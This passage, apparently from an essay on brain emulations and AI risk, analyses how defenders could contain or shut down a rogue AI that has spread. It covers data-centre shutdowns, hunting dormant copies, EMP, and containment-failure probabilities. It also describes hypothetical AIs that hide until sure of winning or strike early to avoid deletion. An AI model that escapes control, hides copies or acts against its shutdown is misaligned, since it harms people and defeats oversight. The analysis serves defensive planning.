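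Secure hardware would therefore matter even more to emulations than it does to us. Defensive AI would also be well suited to helping secure it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) reports that defensive AI has shown promise against cyberattacks but may be poorly equipped for threats where attackers have a bigger advantage.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that powerful, well-behaved AIs could protect the world in many scenarios. Besides the attacker's advantage, he cites a shortage of resources and people's lack of trust in the good AIs. Emulations could help with trust, since people might be more willing to give emergency powers to a copy of someone they know than to a designed AI, but this would not reduce the attacker's advantage.

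The post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if many people control AIs that can improve themselves, whoever attacks first will probably win, by hiding while their AI quickly becomes smarter and better armed. In that case, even AIs that obey their owners could lead to disaster. One reader replied that preventing others from taking over the world might be much easier than taking it over permanently. Defenders would only have to prevent takeovers, but they would have to keep doing so for as long as people could build such AIs.

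### Stopping an AI that has spread

If the AI gets past the first defenders, they could try to shut down whatever it runs on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. In the costly cases, the paper recommends first containing the AI by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Responders would then have to remove the AI before turning anything back on, because it might have left dormant copies on devices around the world.

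In a world of emulations, many of those responding to an unsafe AI would be running in the data centres they had to switch off. A hospital patient might not survive a week without power, but an emulation with a saved state could resume afterwards. Somebody would still have to hunt for dormant copies of the AI during the shutdown, so the defenders would need a team running on separate computers that the AI had never reached.

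Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can survive it. He also wants engineers to build safeguards that rely on physical and mathematical limits, which even a superintelligence couldn't get around. For example, robots could require cryptographic authorisation enforced by their hardware, and people could have a physical way to shut down power plants quickly. These measures would have to be in place before the AI escaped.

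*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) concludes that more drastic methods are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world. It considers shutting down the internet, releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue AI, and exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. A strong pulse over just a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150 explosions, and a windowless building with metal siding could weaken the pulse tenfold.

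Vermeer says the pulse would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI than to humanity's ability to fight back. A civilisation of emulations could hardly ever meet that condition, because the pulse would destroy the computers the emulations ran on. Emulations might do better with the hunting option. Vermeer warns that people could lose control of an AI hunter. A loyal emulation would be less likely to turn on them, though it might also be less able to catch its target.

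Emulations could at least practise responding to attacks by unsafe AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which a mock US National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Emulated officials could repeat such exercises thousands of times, starting from the same saved state each time, and learn which responses worked best. They would have little existing experience to draw on, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

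### How often containment would have to work

Let c be the probability that defenders contain any given unsafe AI before it causes a catastrophe. If emulations build n unsafe AIs over some period, and the outcomes are independent, the defenders contain all of them with probability c^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − c^n

Suppose defenders contain 99% of unsafe AIs (c = 99%). The chance of a catastrophe is then 1% if one unsafe AI is built in a decade, and 63% if 100 are. Defenders would have to contain 99.99% of those 100 to bring the chance back down to 1%. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe for other values.

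| Unsafe builds in a decade | Defenders contain 90% | Defenders contain 99% | Defenders contain 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 10% |

Containment can therefore make a rare mistake survivable, but offers little protection if mistakes are common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the more pessimistic view that containment becomes infeasible once dangerous capabilities have spread.

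The table is based on the assumption that each build tests the defences independently. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the defences are useless against any designed AI, and that otherwise they always work. Then 100 builds would be no riskier than one. Real defences would probably have both independent and shared weaknesses. For example, a tired guard might miss one escape, while a flaw in a widely used chip would help every AI that found it.

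The value of c could also change. Later builders would have better designs and probably more computing power, so c would fall unless the defences improved as quickly.

Confidence in the defences could also encourage people to build unsafe AI. In an earlier example, there was a 0.3% chance that at least one of 10,000 capable people would build it by mistake when the net harm was five times the typical error in their estimates of it. Suppose that defenders could contain 99% of unsafe AIs, and that this reduced the expected net harm of building to three times the typical error. About 13 or 14 of the 10,000 would then build by mistake, and the chance that at least one of their AIs escaped containment would be about 13%. The defences would therefore have made a catastrophe over 40 times as likely. The size of that reduction in harm is invented, but the example shows why defenders might not want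 to advertise how good their defences are.

### Whether failures would serve as warnings

A contained failure could make later builds less likely, because it would make monitors more alert and give every potential builder evidence that building is dangerous. In the earlier example with normal errors, nearly 300 of a billion emulations would mistakenly build an AI whose net harm is five times a typical error. If news of the failure lowered everyone's estimate of the AI's value by one typical error, only about one emulation would build it. With the exponential tails described earlier, the number would fall proportionally much less, from about 425,000 to 103,000.

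Responders would also learn from failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that case studies of AI incidents have already improved understanding of how to respond to them, but that preparing for unknown future incidents is difficult.

But a failure could also teach people how to build the AI. If a lone emulation with a modest computer produced something that took a very large number of defenders to stop, others would know that it was possible and roughly what resources it took. Most of them might be horrified, but a malicious builder would be encouraged. An ambitious builder might decide that the idea was sound and the first builder had been careless.

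In the example with 100 builds and 99% containment, suppose the first failure led to controls that prevented nine-tenths of the later builds. The chance of a catastrophe would fall from 63% to about 10%. If instead details of the design leaked and the total number of builds doubled to 200, the chance would rise to about 87%.

Defenders would therefore want to warn people about the danger without revealing the design. Emulations might do this with Hanson's sealed "safes", if each clan sent in a copy to judge the evidence. Humans today would have to trust an official summary or see the details for themselves.

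However, many failures in private experiments might never become public, so other emulations could repeat an experiment without knowing that it had nearly caused a catastrophe.

The failures that did become public might also be misleading, because they would mostly involve AIs that were weak or attacked too soon. Some people argue that an unsafe AI would always wait until it was sure to win, so there would be no warnings. Otto and SammyDMartin think instead that an AI might attack early because it expected its makers to delete or replace it, was overconfident, or wanted something much smaller than control of the world.

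*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open AI models, argues that societies now have a narrow window to prepare while threats are still fairly limited. Early, clumsy attacks in a world of emulations could give defenders a similar opportunity, as long as they didn't mistake a run of successes for proof that they were safe. If they had contained 100 unsafe AIs in a row, they could be 95% confident of containing at least 97% of similar ones, but those 100 would not include any AI that was still waiting for a better chance to attack.
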